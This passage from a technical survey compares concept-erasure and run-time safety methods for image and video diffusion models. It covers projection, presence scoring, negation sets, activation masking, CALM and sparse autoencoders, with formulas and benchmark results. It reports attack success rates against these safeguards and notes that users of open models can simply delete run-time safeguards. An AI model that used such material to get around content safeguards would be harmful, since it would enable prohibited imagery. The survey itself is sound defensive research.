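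$$p-(p\cdot u)\,u=(1,1,1)-1.4\,(0.8,0.6,0)=(-0.12,\,0.16,\,1).$$

This removes almost all the sexual content, but also 84% of the person component. The beach component is unchanged, so the image will probably show a nearly empty beach. The harmless prompt "a swimmer on a beach" also loses 36% of its person component, changing from $(0,0.6,0.8)$ to $(-0.29,0.38,0.8)$.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) proposes a correction as part of a method called PARSE. Before projecting, PARSE removes from the unsafe direction any part it shares with concepts worth keeping. If "person" is $(0,1,0)$, this leaves $(0.8,0,0)$, or $(1,0,0)$ after rescaling. The nude swimmer then becomes $(0,1,1)$, a swimmer on a beach, and the harmless prompt is unchanged. The result is this clean only because the example gives "person" its own coordinate. The correction also requires a list of concepts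 to keep, which a list of banned words doesn't provide.

### Checking for the concept before subtracting it

Another way to protect harmless prompts is to estimate whether the concept is present and change the prompt only if it is. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, do this before denoising begins. They encode the target's name and subtract the encoding of an empty prompt, which gives a concept direction $\Delta$. The cosine $\alpha$ between the prompt's encoding $e$ and $\Delta$ then determines a presence score between 0 and 1:

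$$\hat\rho=\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\alpha-\beta}{s}\right),\qquad e'=e-\hat\rho\,\Delta .$$

Here $\beta$ is the threshold and $s$ sets how sharply the score changes around it. In the beach example, take $\Delta=u$, $\beta=0.6$ and $s=0.05$. The harmless swimmer prompt has a cosine of 0.36 and a score of 0.008, so it barely changes. The nude swimmer prompt has a cosine of 0.81 and a score of 0.98, and it becomes $(0.21,0.41,1)$. This keeps more of the person than plain projection does, but it also keeps some sexual content. The score can't exceed 1, so the method subtracts at most $\Delta$, whereas plain projection subtracted $1.4\Delta$ from this prompt.

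Setting the threshold requires labelled prompts, even though the method needs no training. Xiong and colleagues set it by comparing the cosines of prompts that contain a concept with those of prompts that don't, so someone has to supply both kinds. Such prompts are easy to write for "nudity", but people may disagree about which prompts contain "humiliation".

When several concepts are present, Semantic Surgery encodes their names together as one comma-separated phrase. Subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove their shared meaning, "bird", twice. The U-Net can also bring a concept back after the method removes it from the prompt, based on what usually appears in such scenes. To correct this, an optional loop runs a detector on the finished picture and applies a stronger subtraction if the detector finds the concept. With that loop, a new category needs a detector as well as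 a name.

*Semantic Surgery* reports that only one instance of explicit content remained in its nudity test, with an FID of 12.2. The paper also claims that the method is robust, but Saha and colleagues compared 15 methods on nudity, styles and objects and found it mostly vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

*GrOCE* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tries to find words related to the target automatically. It treats the words in the text encoder's vocabulary as points in a network and links those with similar encodings. It then measures how strongly the target's influence spreads along the links and keeps the eight most affected words within two links of the target. For "bear", these might include "grizzly" and "panda". Finally, it weakens the parts of each prompt token that point towards these words, giving the closest words the most weight.

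GrOCE is one of the least demanding methods because a person supplies only the name. After it removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a score for how well pictures match Snoopy prompts fell from 28.63 to 16.92, compared with 20.12 for MACE. FID for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu was 0, which suggests that the method did not affect those prompts. But the experiments covered cartoon characters and artists' styles, which have few, clear relatives. The eight closest relatives of "violence" could include "conflict" or "action", and the network doesn't record which of them a content policy allows.

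### Training-free methods that need examples

Safe Denoisers needs a set of images to avoid, which its developers call a negation set. *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* lists unsafe images, copyrighted material and private data as possible contents. The idea follows from how averages work. At each step, the generator in effect estimates the average clean image that could lie behind the current noisy one. Call this average $D$, and let $\pi$ be the probability that the noisy image came from an unsafe picture. Then $D$ is a mixture of a safe and an unsafe average:

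$$D=(1-\pi)D_{safe}+\pi D_{unsafe}.$$

Solving for the safe average gives

$$D_{safe}=D+\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,(D-D_{unsafe}).$$

If $D=3$ at some location, $D_{unsafe}=7$ and $\pi=0.2$, the safe value is 2. The generator provides $D$, and the negation set provides an estimate of $D_{unsafe}$. The exact weight is impractical to compute, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out, because it would require a comparison with nearly all the safe training data at every step. The method also assumes that safe images far outnumber unsafe ones, according to *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026).

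The developers claim the best safety results to date on CoPro, the collection of harmful concepts made for Latent Guard. A team can add a category without training anything, but it has to find pictures that cover the category's range and keep them available to the system. If the set for violence contains only stabbings, it probably gives little protection against strangling. Without special permission, a team can't use the method for content that is illegal to possess.

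ConceptPrune and ActErase both work on the network's feed-forward layers, which process each location separately after the attention layers have mixed in the prompt. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong et al., 2026) describes ConceptPrune as finding the neurons associated with a concept over several denoising steps and setting them to zero. This requires running the model on the concept first. It also changes the network itself, so ConceptPrune is "training-free" only in the sense that it uses no gradient training.

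ActErase leaves the weights unchanged and replaces activations, the numbers that a layer produces while the model runs. It needs pairs of prompts, one with the target and one without. Comparing their activations gives a mask $M$ that marks where the target matters, and the system stores average activations $x_{avg}$ from the harmless prompts. During generation, it computes

$$x_p=M\odot x_{avg}+(1-M)\odot x_t ,$$

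where $x_t$ holds the current activations. If the mask is $(1,0)$, the stored values are $(0.2,0.5)$ and the current ones are $(0.9,0.4)$, the layer passes on $(0.2,0.4)$.

In Sun and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, ActErase reduced the number of exposed body parts across the 4,703 I2P prompts from 665 to 6, while ConceptPrune left 33. Attacks succeeded at most 1.9% of the time against ActErase and up to 22.5% against ConceptPrune. These are strong results for a method without training, but at least one other result in the comparison is odd. AdaVD, which projects the target out of the value vectors in cross-attention, left 582 exposed parts and had an FID of 163, whereas Saha and colleagues measured an FID of 15.5 for it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sun and colleagues' version of AdaVD probably wasn't working as intended, so an independent test of ActErase would be useful.

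Prototype guidance needs far more material. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 400 prompts written from templates for each harmful concept. Each is paired with a prompt that keeps the scene but omits the concept, for example by changing "artistic nude silhouette" to "casual clothing". The method generates four images from every prompt, or 3,200 per concept, and an image encoder turns them into vectors. Subtracting each safe vector from each unsafe vector for the same scene gives 6,400 differences, which clustering reduces to 16 prototypes. For violence, separate prototypes might represent bloodshed, gunfights and riots.

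A generator can't use image vectors as prompts, so the method learns an artificial prompt for each prototype through 2,000 gradient steps. The paper calls this training-free because the generator doesn't change, but a new category still requires gradient training. At run time, the system finds the prototype closest to the user's prompt and, if the match is close enough, subtracts it the same way SLD subtracts its safety text.

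On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a detector flagged 5.2% of the I2P images as inappropriate, compared with 35.6% for the unedited model and 8.8% for SAFREE. Shocking content was the hardest category, at 10.1%, and two weight-editing methods, RECE and TRCE, did slightly better on it. The overall result suggests that several examples of a broad category work better than one mixed signal, although the test doesn't separate the effect of using images from the effect of using 16 directions.

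*Example-Based Spatial Guidance* also divides a category into parts, but with much less preparation. Its method, EBSG, uses a pack for each category, with keywords, optional images and a safe anchor for each part. The parts of "sexual content", for example, might be nudity, sexual acts and suggestive poses. EBSG first compares the direction in which the prompt is steering the image with the direction of the whole category. Once the cosine similarity between the two passes a threshold, EBSG stays active for the remaining steps. It marks which part of the category each region of the image resembles and steers that region towards the matching anchor.

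The pictures help with indirect prompts, such as "a dark exchange in an alley" for a drug deal, where no word matches the list. According to the paper, packs with only labels still worked, as did minimal packs written by a language model. A team could therefore start with words and add pictures only for the parts the words miss.

PARSE, the projection method from the beach example, builds its own preserve list, so people don't have to list neighbours themselves. It indexes how each of the text encoder's vocabulary tokens steers the generator, selects those that steer it towards the target, and protects the rest, about 40,000 tokens. Building the index takes 4.9 hours on high-end hardware. Each removal takes another 10.7 minutes and needs examples of the target, which PARSE uses to train new text vectors that can still bring the concept back. It then removes those too. Its developers also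 call the method training-free. After a nudity edit on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an attack that optimises text vectors directly succeeded 3.4% of the time against PARSE, compared with 86.3% against AdaVD.

| Method | What a new category needs | Gradient training for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompts, SLD | Words and a strength setting | No |
| SAFREE | Phrases | No |
| Semantic Surgery | A name, prompts to set the threshold and, optionally, a detector | No |
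| GrOCE | A name | No |
| EBSG | Words and anchors for each part of the category, with optional pictures | No |
| Safe Denoisers | Images to avoid | No |
| ActErase | Prompt pairs and stored activations | No |
| Prototype guidance | 400 prompt pairs and 3,200 generated images | Yes, for the artificial prompts |
| PARSE | A name and examples of the target | Yes, to find text vectors that restore it |

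For the methods that need only words, adding a category takes minutes, although none of them covers a category that nobody has listed.

### Newer generators and video

Methods that act on the prompt or the guidance transfer to new architectures more easily than methods that edit particular layers, because most text-to-image and text-to-video models encode a prompt and use guidance. The table shows the share of outputs with the unwanted content before and after applying each method. The image tests cover nudity, and the video test, SafeSora, has a separate score for each category.

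| Method | Generator | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | SDXL | P4D | 70.9% | 28.5% |
| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 | P4D | 71.5% | 27.1% |
| SAFREE | Stable Diffusion 3 | Ring-A-Bell | 64.6% | 43.0% |
| Prototype guidance | SDXL | P4D | 71% | 17% |
| Prototype guidance | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | P4D | 72% | 9% |
| SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B (video) | SafeSora, sexual | 75.8% | 30.3% |
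| SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B (video) | SafeSora, violence | 80.1% | 59.0% |
| SAFREE | CogVideoX-5B (video) | SafeSora, racism | 73.3% | 64.4% |

*Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure* reports results for Stable Diffusion 3.5, but its scores for the unedited model match, after rounding, those that Yoon and colleagues published for Stable Diffusion 3. The scores before and after editing may therefore come from different versions of the model.

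On video, SAFREE removed more than half of the sexual content but only about an eighth of the racist content. Racism takes many visual forms, as does the hate content that Chen and colleagues left out of their benchmark, so a few phrases probably capture racism poorly.

*Inference-Time Concept Suppression and Video-Centric Evaluation for Text-to-Video Models* (Chen and Feng, 2026) introduces SIRUS, a method designed for video. SIRUS needs only a list of aliases for the target concept, which it inserts into templates such as "a video of [alias] in a scene". It uses the resulting prompts to build an unsafe space much like SAFREE's and weakens tokens that match it. It also predicts what would bring the concept back and subtracts that during denoising.

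Chen and Feng sampled 16 frames from each video and counted a removal as successful if a classifier found the target in fewer than four. For nudity on CogVideoX, SIRUS succeeded in 80% of videos and SAFREE in 52%. On Wan2.2, a more recent generator, SIRUS succeeded in 74%. Churches and parachutes were harder to remove, with success rates of about 50% on both generators. The criterion is lenient for illegal content, since a video with three nude frames still counts as a success.

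### Slower generation, settings and collateral damage

Run-time methods usually slow the generation of every image. At each step, SLD and SIRUS add a third prediction, for the unwanted content, to the usual two. EBSG also needs a third prediction, to check for the category. Once EBSG becomes active, its formula requires two more predictions for each part of the category, one for the unsafe direction and one for the anchor.

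Yoon and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics card with 100 denoising steps. SLD-Max took 9.82 seconds per image and SAFREE 9.85, compared with 6.78 for a model edited with ESD. Training ESD took about 4,500 seconds. SAFREE skips that training but takes about three seconds longer per image, so its total time exceeds ESD's after about 1,470 images, which a busy service would generate quickly. Run-time methods compare even less well with UCE, whose edit took about one second.

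Other timings are less clear. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure* reports 1.0 second per image for both SAFREE and its own method, and 1.1 for ESD. Its method needs a third prediction whenever a prototype matches, so its 1.0-second figure may come mostly from prompts that matched none. The paper also gives 5.7 seconds as the time to erase a concept, which can't include generating the images, because 3,200 images at one second each take almost an hour.

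People also have to choose a strength for SLD, a threshold for Semantic Surgery, and both for each category in EBSG. The SAFREE experiments all used the same sensitivity setting, which makes the method easier to extend. But a team would still have to test ordinary pictures after adding a category, because a longer list gives the projection more directions to remove.

When SAFREE was used to remove Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, GPT-4o recognised the style in 35% of pictures, down from 95%. Recognition of other artists also fell, from 95% to 85%. SLD-Medium kept recognition of other artists at 91% but didn't reduce recognition of Van Gogh at all.

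The typical damage from removing nudity is the loss of the person, as in the beach example. SIRUS kept a person in 78.5% of the video frames that originally showed one. Without the part that subtracts the concept during denoising, it kept 87.9%, but successful removals fell from 80% to 42%. Chen and Feng report that a competing method, T2VUnlearning, removed nudity from 88% of videos, often by erasing the person. A nudity detector counts such videos as successes, and often does the same with meaningless noise. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* therefore uses a vision-language model with a separate label for irrelevant pictures.

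### Hosted services and open releases

Anyone who downloads a model can remove a run-time safeguard, because the word list, projection or negation set is part of the surrounding software and the original generator's weights are unchanged. A user can delete that code or load the weights into another program. This takes very little skill and no attack prompts, and even the best scores in this section no longer apply once the safeguard is gone.

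On a hosted service, the provider runs every step between the prompt and the picture, so users can't switch off the safeguard, though they can look for wordings that get past it. The provider can also extend the list for everyone at once, whereas a developer who has released a model can't update the copies people have already downloaded. The provider still has to protect its weights from theft and make sure no user option, such as a custom negative prompt, replaces its own text.

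Weight edits suit an open release better. *TEA* describes removal through training as persistent. Further training can bring removed content back, but a user needs pictures, computing time and some knowledge of training to do it.

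## Can one general "unsafe" signal cover categories nobody listed?

On present evidence, a signal learned from known kinds of harm sometimes reduces a kind that its developers left out, but the effect is weak and hard to predict. Strengthening the signal damages harmless content.

One general signal could plausibly cover unlisted categories. Violence, self-harm and sexual content might share a quality of being unsafe, which a text encoder would represent as one direction or a small group of directions, called a subspace. A developer could learn that direction or subspace once and remove it from every prompt, without new words, pictures or labels for the unlisted categories.

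### Measuring coverage

Park and colleagues tested this idea on seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. They used ChatGPT to write 30 unsafe terms for each category, such as "extortion" and "strangulation", and lists of harmless terms for comparison. Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder turned each term into a single vector of 768 numbers.

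Singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the length of a set of vectors. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to build a subspace for one concept at a time, from words and sentences that a language model writes. Park and colleagues pooled the terms from several categories to get a general unsafe subspace.

Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The coverage of a term with vector $e$ is the share of its squared length that lies inside:

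$$\mathrm{cov}(e;U)=\frac{\lVert U^{T}e\rVert^2}{\lVert e\rVert^2}.$$

To test transfer, the team left out one category at a time and computed the subspace from the other six. Their held-out transfer ratio is the average coverage of the missing category divided by that of the six. Suppose the subspace consists of the first two of three coordinates. A term from a known category at $(2,2,1)$ has a squared length of 9, of which 8 lies in the subspace, so its coverage is 8/9. A term from the missing category at $(2,1,2)$ has a coverage of 5/9. The ratio is 5/8, or 0.63. A ratio near 1 would mean that the subspace captures the missing category about as well as the known ones.

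Coverage of the missing category stayed far below that of the others, however large the subspace. But the comparison favours the known categories, because the subspace was computed from the same terms used to measure their coverage. New words for a known category would probably score lower too. Two subspaces computed for the same category from separate samples of ten terms had an average overlap of only 0.56, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for harmless categories. Incomplete word lists are therefore part of the problem, along with missing categories.

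The subspaces of different unsafe categories overlapped by only 0.028 on average, close to the 0.021 for unrelated harmless categories and well below the 0.076 for groups of dog breeds, which served as an example of a coherent family. This low overlap doesn't rule out a common unsafe direction, because the calculation first subtracts each category's average vector, which would remove any component present in every unsafe term.

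A single direction probably does separate unsafe terms from general harmless ones. The team trained a linear classifier to score terms along such a direction, and it recognised 94.5% of unsafe terms that it hadn't trained on. Those terms presumably came from the same seven categories as the training terms, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would recognise unsafe terms from other categories.

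### Why removing more directions does damage

If a small subspace misses too much, the obvious remedy is a larger one. How large it would have to be depends on how widely the unsafe terms spread, which Park and colleagues measured by effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the variation that lies along direction $j$. Four directions with equal shares give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

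The effective rank was about 22 for a single category and 187 for all seven together. Part of the rise comes from the longer list, because the effective rank can't exceed the number of terms, which grew from 30 to 210. The two figures are also slightly inconsistent, since seven lists with an effective rank of 22 should have a combined rank of no more than about 160. Even so, the terms clearly spread over many more directions than a compact signal would.

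Each direction removed can take harmless meaning with it, as with the swimmer on the beach. If "surgery" has a value of 1 for injury, 1 for blades and 2 for hospitals, its squared length is 6. Removing the injury direction takes away a sixth of that, and removing blades as well brings the total loss to a third. Removing more directions can increase the loss but never reduce it.

To see which harmless terms are most likely to be wrongly flagged, the team listed some that are close to unsafe ones, from combat sports, historical conflict, action films, emergency medicine, and hunting and butchery. The linear classifier flagged 27.0% of these terms, compared with 3.4% of general harmless terms. Some errors were unavoidable for a classifier that sees only the word, because "bleeding" is on both the self-harm and medical lists, and "skinning" is on both the shocking and butchery lists.

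Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Concepts to Interactions*, make the same point about knives. A chef and an attacker may both hold one, so a method that suppresses "knife" everywhere can leave the chef cutting vegetables with bare hands.

Park and colleagues then removed the pooled subspace and measured how far each term moved and how many of its ten nearest neighbours it kept. Unsafe terms changed most, as intended, followed by harmless terms close to them and then general harmless terms. With larger subspaces, even the general terms began to lose their neighbours. The order was the same with two other text encoders, T5 and the larger OpenCLIP encoder that SDXL uses.

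### Does the same happen in pictures?

These measurements cover isolated terms, each reduced to one vector. A generator receives a separate vector for every token of a full prompt, and its later layers can combine those vectors in ways that don't appear in the text encoder's output. The measurements apply most directly to SAFREE, which projects an unsafe subspace out of the prompt. They are weaker evidence about SLD, which steers the denoising process, and weaker still about methods that check finished images.

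Two earlier experiments provide some of the missing evidence. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) steered generators away from one category while prompting for another, using 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts, and counted the harmful pictures. Their Stable Diffusion 1.5 results use SLD.

| Category the guidance avoids | SD 1.5, sexual prompts | SD 1.5, violent prompts | SD 3, sexual prompts | SD 3, violent prompts |
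|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 7.8% | 33.0% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 40.4% | 22.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 50.2% | 30.4% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | 43.8% | 33.4% |
| All categories together | 48.8% | 13.6% | 18.2% | 24.0% |

How well guidance transfers to an unlisted category depends on the category. Guidance against any of the other categories substantially reduced violent pictures, perhaps because crime and hate often involve weapons or injuries. Guidance against other categories barely reduced sexual pictures, so a team that had listed everything except sexual content would have had little protection against it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, guidance against hate made sexual pictures more common.

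Combining all the categories into one signal also weakened it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, sexual pictures fell only to 48.8%, compared with 3.2% for guidance against sexual content alone. Combining categories doesn't always weaken the signal this much. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, SLD-Max removed over 90% of nudity with a combined list of 14 keywords. The wording also matters, as the combined signal reduced sexual pictures to 25.8% with a more detailed list of 42 keywords.

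A second experiment is more encouraging about transfer. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted existing methods to two newer generators and left sexual content out of what they gave each method. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, SAFREE reduced the rate of unsafe pictures for sexual prompts from 29.6% to 22.3%, a cut of about a quarter, compared with about a fifth across all seven categories. ESD reduced the rate for sexual prompts by a third, compared with about a fifth overall. Both methods therefore worked at least as well on the omitted category as on the listed ones, though neither worked well on any of them. Some I2P prompts also have more than one label, so the methods may have learned about sexual content from prompts for other categories.

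On FLUX.1, the same version of SAFREE raised the overall share of unsafe pictures from 24.7% to 30.1%. That probably reflects a poor fit between SAFREE and the generator, so it is weak evidence about transfer.

Xue and colleagues also developed their own method, SafeDIG, which learns features from the difference between a generator's internal activations for a harmful prompt and for a safe rewrite of it. When they applied features from six other categories to the middle layers of FLUX.1, the share of unsafe pictures from sexual prompts barely changed, from 16.5% to 16.2%. It fell to 11.8% after they adapted part of the system with a small set of sexual examples (64 or 256, depending on the setup). In the text encoder, features from the six categories alone reduced the share to 13.9%, and the extra examples reduced it to 12.9%. With violence as the missing category, the text-encoder features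 reduced unsafe pictures from 23.7% to 18.9% before any adaptation. A general signal can therefore reduce unsafe pictures in a new category, but a few dozen or a few hundred examples can reduce them much further.

### Choosing one category at a time

One response to these results is to keep the categories separate and let the system choose between them. Xiang, Hong and colleagues do this with a method called CASG. At each denoising step, it computes how each category's words would change the noise prediction, and how the user's prompt changes it:

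$$g_i=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h_i)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),\qquad g_p=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),$$

where $h_i$ is the text for category $i$ and $c$ is the prompt. It picks the category whose $g_i$ has the highest cosine similarity to $g_p$ and applies SLD with that category alone. If $g_p=(3,4)$, a category at $(4,3)$ has a similarity of 0.96 and one at $(5,0)$ has 0.6, so CASG picks the first. The choice can change from one step to the next. A version for SAFREE picks the category that accounts for most of the prompt's encoding.

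On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding CASG to SLD reduced the rate of harmful images from 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts written for video generators, and from 12.7% to 10.2% on I2P. Image quality hardly changed. When GPT-4o instead chose the category once, from the prompt, the rates were 12.3% and 11.6%. CASG needs no labels beyond the word lists, but it makes a separate noise prediction for every category at every step, so each added category slows generation.

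CASG always picks the closest category on its list, even when none fits the prompt well. The effect of anti-hate guidance on sexual prompts shows what a wrong choice can do. Park and colleagues later tested CASG on Ring-A-Bell, a set of attack prompts for nudity, where 72.2% of attacks succeeded against SAFREE with CASG and 27.8% against SAFREE alone. CASG competes with their own method, but the gap suggests that attack prompts can lead CASG to the wrong category.

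### How CALM works

CALM, Park and colleagues' own method, can choose several categories for a prompt and also specifies where the prompt should move. Its bank of matched texts holds 30 pairs of terms per category. For a prompt with encoding $x$, and a pair with encodings $u_i$ (unsafe) and $b_i$ (harmless), it computes the margin

$$m_i=\cos(x,u_i)-\cos(x,b_i).$$

A positive margin means the prompt is closer to the unsafe term. CALM combines the margins in each category into a score, giving the largest margins extra weight, and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no score is positive, it leaves the prompt and the generation unchanged.

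For each selected category, CALM averages the differences between unsafe and harmless terms to get a direction $q$ of length one. It then changes only those tokens that lie on the unsafe side of a boundary, or too close to it. With one selected category, a token $h$ over the limit becomes

$$h^*=h-(q^{T}h+0.05\lVert h\rVert)\,q ,$$

which is the smallest move that takes it just past the boundary. If $q=(1,0)$, the token $(3,4)$ has length 5 and moves to $(-0.25,4)$. The token $(-1,4)$ is already far enough on the safe side and stays where it is. Plain projection would have changed both.

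Unsafe content can still appear during denoising, so CALM makes a similar correction to the noise predictions in the first 30% of steps. It compares the predictions for the unsafe and harmless terms, then subtracts only the part of the prompt's effect that points towards the unsafe terms.

The table shows the share of Ring-A-Bell attacks that succeeded:

| Generator | No safeguard | SLD | SAFREE | CALM |
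|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 64.6% | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| SDXL | 69.6% | 70.9% | 30.4% | 24.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 73.4% | 64.6% | 72.2% | 43.0% |
| SANA1.5 | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.8% | 16.5% |
| OmniGen2 | 62.0% | 55.7% | 32.9% | 19.0% |

CALM did best on every generator, but FLUX.1 still produced nudity for over 40% of the attack prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ordinary pictures kept almost the same quality, with an FID of 24.68 compared with 24.53 without a safeguard. Each picture took 7.69 seconds instead of 5.52, about 39% longer.

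These attack tests measure only nudity. A broader test used 379 I2P prompts and a vision-language model as judge. CALM reduced the average unsafe rate across the seven categories from 37.8% to 15.9%, the lowest of the methods compared, but it was about level with the best competitor when a second judge was used. That competitor was a version of SLD with an added correction called SGF.

Choosing categories for each prompt may matter less than the geometric analysis suggests. In a small test with 30 prompts per trial, letting CALM use all seven categories instead of three left the attack success rate at 6.7% and made prompt matching slightly worse. The attack success rate was 45.6% when one pooled subspace was removed from every prompt, and 28.9% when CALM ran without its text correction. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to come from the paired terms and the way CALM applies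 them. Because the test used nudity attacks, it doesn't show how much choosing categories matters for prompts that mix several kinds of harm.

### What a new category still needs

CALM needs less supervision but still requires some for each category. ChatGPT wrote the pairs from one request per category, and nobody selected or corrected them. Sets of pairs written by Gemini and Qwen3-8B worked about as well. Results were also about as good with a quarter of the pairs, about seven or eight per category, although that test used only 30 prompts. For a team whose policy changes often, generating pairs this way is far less work than collecting pictures or labelling thousands of prompts.

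Someone still has to name the category, and should probably read the pairs. In the published bank, "hanging" seems to be paired with "hammock", "shooting" with "photography" and "beating" with "drumming". These are closer to puns than to safe versions of the same scene. Averaging over 30 pairs reduces the effect of one odd counterpart, but the bank doesn't define what should replace a hanging under a content policy.

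Park and colleagues didn't test CALM on prompts from a category they had removed from its bank, which would be the natural counterpart to their held-out analysis. The closest result comes from ViSU, the 20-category dataset behind Safe-CLIP. CALM's bank has seven categories. A judge found unsafe content in 32.0% of the unprotected model's pictures, 20.5% of SAFREE's, 11.5% of CALM's and 9.0% of Safe-CLIP's. CALM's result is impressive because Safe-CLIP had trained on other examples from ViSU and CALM hadn't. But with only 200 pictures per method, CALM and Safe-CLIP differ by five pictures, and many of ViSU's categories probably overlap with CALM's seven.

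A category that differs from all seven could leave every score at or below zero, in which case CALM does nothing. Harm that comes from a combination of harmless things, as in the Grok bikini pictures, is especially likely to get through. Gong and colleagues address combinations with DGSR, a small added network that estimates, while the image is being generated, which relations between phrases in the prompt are harmful. They report the lowest attack success rate in 10 of 12 image tests. However, DGSR learns those relations from matched safe and unsafe prompts, so a new kind of harmful combination would probably need new pairs and more training.

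## Can features learned without labels be switched off later?

Features learned without labels can be switched off later to remove styles and objects that appeared in the features' training data and, to some extent, nudity. Removal is much weaker for concepts missing from that data. Someone must still choose the features for each new category and check the results.

A developer first trains a small network, without labels, to split a generator's internal activity into thousands of features. When a content policy later bans something, the developer finds the features that respond to it and disables them. The training requires the most computation, but the developer only has to do it once and can do it before anyone has written the policy.

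### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Inside the generator, a vector $x$ of perhaps a thousand numbers describes each region of the picture. A single number in it rarely stands for a single thing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of $z$ gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ gives its direction. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$ plus a small term that reactivates unused features. Neither term uses concept labels, so the SAE can be trained on unlabelled data. The limit on active features pushes the SAE to learn features that represent recurring things, such as fur or brick.

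Suppose "fur" has the direction $(1,0)$ and "wound" has $(0.6,0.8)$. The vector $(2.2,1.6)$ is then one unit of fur plus two of wound. Setting the wound feature to zero leaves $(1,0)$, which is just fur.

A transcoder has the same structure but learns to reproduce a layer's output $y$ from its input. The standard version minimises

$$\lVert\hat y-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 ,$$

where the second term adds up the sizes of the feature activations and pushes them towards zero. Because it does the layer's job, a transcoder can replace the layer.

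### SAeUron

In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion's cross-attention blocks. They disabled each block in turn to see what it contributed, then chose one block for objects and another for styles. Each block produces a 16 × 16 grid of vectors at every denoising step, so one picture made in 50 steps gives 12,800 training examples. Their SAEs have 20,480 features, of which about 32 are active at each position.

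To remove a concept $c$, they compare each feature's average activation on prompts that contain the concept, $\mu_i(c)$, with its average on prompts that don't, $\mu_i(\neg c)$:

$$\mathrm{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(c)}-\frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j\mu_j(\neg c)} .$$

A feature that makes up 6% of all activation on dog prompts and 1% on other prompts scores 0.05. A feature that makes up 6% on both scores zero, so the method does not switch it off. The scoring used 80 prompts per object and 20 per style. These prompts are labelled examples, although the only label is the object or style named in the prompt. At each denoising step, the method selected one feature for a style and an average of about two for an object.

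While generating a picture, SAeUron multiplies each selected activation by $\gamma\,\mu_i(c)$ wherever it is higher than usual. The strength $\gamma$ is negative, so the method removes the concept and also pushes the picture away from it. With $\gamma=-1$ and an average $\mu_i(c)$ of 0.5, an activation of 2 on a wound feature becomes −1.

Cywiński and Deja tested the method on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, using a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them. Each table cell lists the scores for removal, retention of related concepts and retention of unrelated concepts. The other methods' scores come from the benchmark's developers.

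| Method | Removing a style | Removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96%, 99%, 99% | 79%, 95%, 96% |
| SalUn | 86%, 90%, 95% | 87%, 96%, 100% |
| SPM | 61%, 92%, 84% | 71%, 91%, 82% |
| ESD | 99%, 81%, 94% | 92%, 56%, 44% |
| UCE | 98%, 60%, 48% | 94%, 39%, 35% |

SAeUron did best on styles because it removed almost as much as ESD with hardly any damage to other content. When applied to 49 of the 50 styles at once, it achieved 99% removal and 97% retention of the remaining style.

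However, the SAEs' training data already included every concept they later removed. The 81,600 training prompts covered the benchmark's 20 objects in each of its 50 styles, and also without a style. Although the activations were unlabelled, someone had chosen prompts that contained these concepts.

The UnlearnDiffAtk attack barely affected the scores for style removal but greatly reduced those for object removal. Cywiński and Deja argue that most of the attack's successes on objects are false, because the classifier must pick one of 20 objects even when the picture contains none of them. Successful attacks raised the measured similarity between the pictures and the object's name only from 0.233 to 0.240, which supports their explanation.

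### BLOCK

BLOCK, the method in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, acts much earlier. It uses a transcoder to replace the layer that passes the encoded prompt to the generator. Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Infinity all have such a layer. The first two are diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, while Infinity builds them piece by piece from coarse to fine. In the diffusion models, BLOCK also replaces a second small network that processes a summary of the whole prompt.

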